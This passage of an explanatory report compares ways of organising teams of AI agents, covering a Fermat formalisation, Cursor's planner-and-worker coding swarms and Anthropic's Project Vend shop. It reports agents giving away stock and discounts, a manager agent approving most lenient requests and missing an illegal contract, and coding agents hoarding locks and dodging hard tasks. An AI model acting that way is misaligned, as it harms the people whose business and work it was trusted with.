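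That project, described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), produced the first complete formal proof in September. It took 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens, and the proof contained 29,500 intermediate theorems. The November team used a third as many tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. But the model, the number of agents, the tools and the starting material had all changed, so the comparison can't show how much the lead contributed. A fairer test would run the same 1,000 agents with the same database but without a lead.

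The September project provides better evidence for shared records. Its early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Moving to a platform called Prove2Me solved the problem. Prove2Me linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on. Any agent could split a statement further, and other agents could ask which pieces were ready to prove. A researcher gave direction, but the agents didn't need a manager to assign each piece.

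### Managers against teams of equals

Anthropic's game-building experiment compared three sets of instructions. The first let agents form their own teams, the second had them join teams with prescribed roles, and the third had them take assignments from one agent named as chief executive. The groups had 10 to 80 agents and all ran for 12 hours, but they may have used different numbers of tokens.

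Naming a chief executive made little difference, but the games were bad under every arrangement, so this was a weak test. The choice of model mattered much more. In groups of 80 agents, newer models completed most of the code changes they proposed, unlike Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

Another of Anthropic's experiments compared a team of equals with agents that didn't communicate. The team's 45 agents shared a forum while looking for security flaws in 15 software projects, and a separate agent decided which findings counted. The team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 10 per million, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3 per million. But the independent agents had instructions to search only the core code, and about half of the team's findings were elsewhere. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token when counting only flaws in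 core code. The team's advantage may therefore have come mostly from choosing where to look.

Cursor, a company that makes coding software, first had its agents work as equals, then abandoned that design. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes agents that claimed tasks in a shared file, with a lock to stop two agents taking the same one. The agents held the locks too long or forgot to release them, and 20 agents got through only as much work as two or three. Replacing the locks with a better system made coordination more reliable, but no agent took responsibility for difficult tasks, and they still made small, safe changes instead.

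Cursor then separated planners from workers. Planners explored the code, created tasks and could start more planners for particular areas. Each worker completed its task without coordinating with the others, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of workers wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in close to a week. Cursor dropped the integrator, a senior role that handled quality and conflicts, because it caused more delays than it prevented.

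This is an engineer's account and not a controlled comparison, since Cursor published no scores for the two arrangements on the same job. It is still useful because it shows that the equal agents did not volunteer for hard tasks, a problem a planner can fix by assigning them.

Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* reports a later experiment that measured the effect of changes within the hierarchy. An old and a new version of Cursor's system each had four hours to build SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. Both versions used planners and workers, with the same models. Depending on the models, the new version passed 73% to 85% of a hidden set of tests by the deadline, and the old one passed 11% to 77%.

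The old planners often duplicated or undid each other's work. In the run with Grok 4.5, they created three packages for the same query language and caused more than 70,000 conflicting edits, compared with fewer than 1,000 in the new version. The new planners had to make design decisions themselves and record them in shared documents, and a neutral agent resolved conflicting edits. Cursor made many other changes, so the result is stronger evidence for better coordination in general than for any one method.

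Every combination of models produced similar quality in the new system, but the costs differed widely. Using GPT-5.5 for every role cost $10,565. Using Claude Opus 4.8 to plan and the cheaper Composer 2.5 to do the work cost $1,339, only $411 of it for the workers. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 as single agents but graded those runs only informally, so the experiment doesn't show whether the hierarchy was necessary.

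### An AI chief executive in a real shop

Running a whole workflow is harder than dividing one job. Masters and colleagues (2025), cited by Liu, treat managing teams of people and AI agents as a partially observable stochastic game, in which several players act, chance affects what happens, and nobody sees the full situation.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an AI manager in a small but real shop in Anthropic's offices. An agent called Claudius ran the shop and lost money, partly by offering discounts and giving away stock. In the second phase, Anthropic added a chief executive agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and reviewed Claudius's financial decisions.

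Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash, the chief executive, approved about 89% of requests for lenient treatment of customers, close to the 93% of permission prompts that human users of Claude Code approve. Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, both of which give up all of the revenue, while a discount gives up only part. The shop began to make money, though Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite Cash.

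Anthropic blames this partly on Cash and Claudius running on the same model and so sharing many blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions months later at a fixed price, neither agent objected. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

Anthropic thinks procedures helped more than pressure from the manager. Claudius had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them, which made its offers less generous but more realistic. A separate agent for custom clothing also did well, probably because its job was clearly distinct. But Anthropic also introduced newer models and better tools, and employees grew tired of pressing for deals. The shop's profits can't show how much each change contributed, or whether a single agent with the same tools would have done as well.

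### What separates success from failure

Four conditions recur in these cases, but the evidence for them varies in strength.

| Condition | Best evidence | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| A capable manager | Liu's strong and weak managers, with the same workers | Tested, on 50 problems |
| Shared written records | Prove2Me, and Cursor's shared design documents | Partly tested, because other things changed too |
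| Independent parts | Good results in web research, bad results in building games | Inferred from different tasks |
| Cheap checking | Lean in the Fermat projects | Inferred for hierarchies |

A job may not need independent parts as much as the table suggests. In Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), 16 agents working on shared code wrote a compiler that can build the Linux kernel. A compiler has many interdependent parts, as do Cursor's browser and database. When parts depend on each other, agents probably need better shared records rather than a different kind of job.

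Cuadron and Gupta found that outside tests improved the work of single agents, so the case for easy checking does not rest on inference alone. However, none of these studies ran the same hierarchy with and without such tests. A capable manager can also fail if it delegates indiscriminately, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

For the cloud bill, the company should probably try a single agent first if the usage records for 40 servers and 14 databases fit comfortably in one context window. If they don't, one worker should take the servers and another the databases, because each job involves a lot of reading and the results are fairly easy to check against the provider's records. The manager should choose the contract itself, because the choice depends on both workers' results and a third worker would add another handoff in which the number of servers could go out of date.
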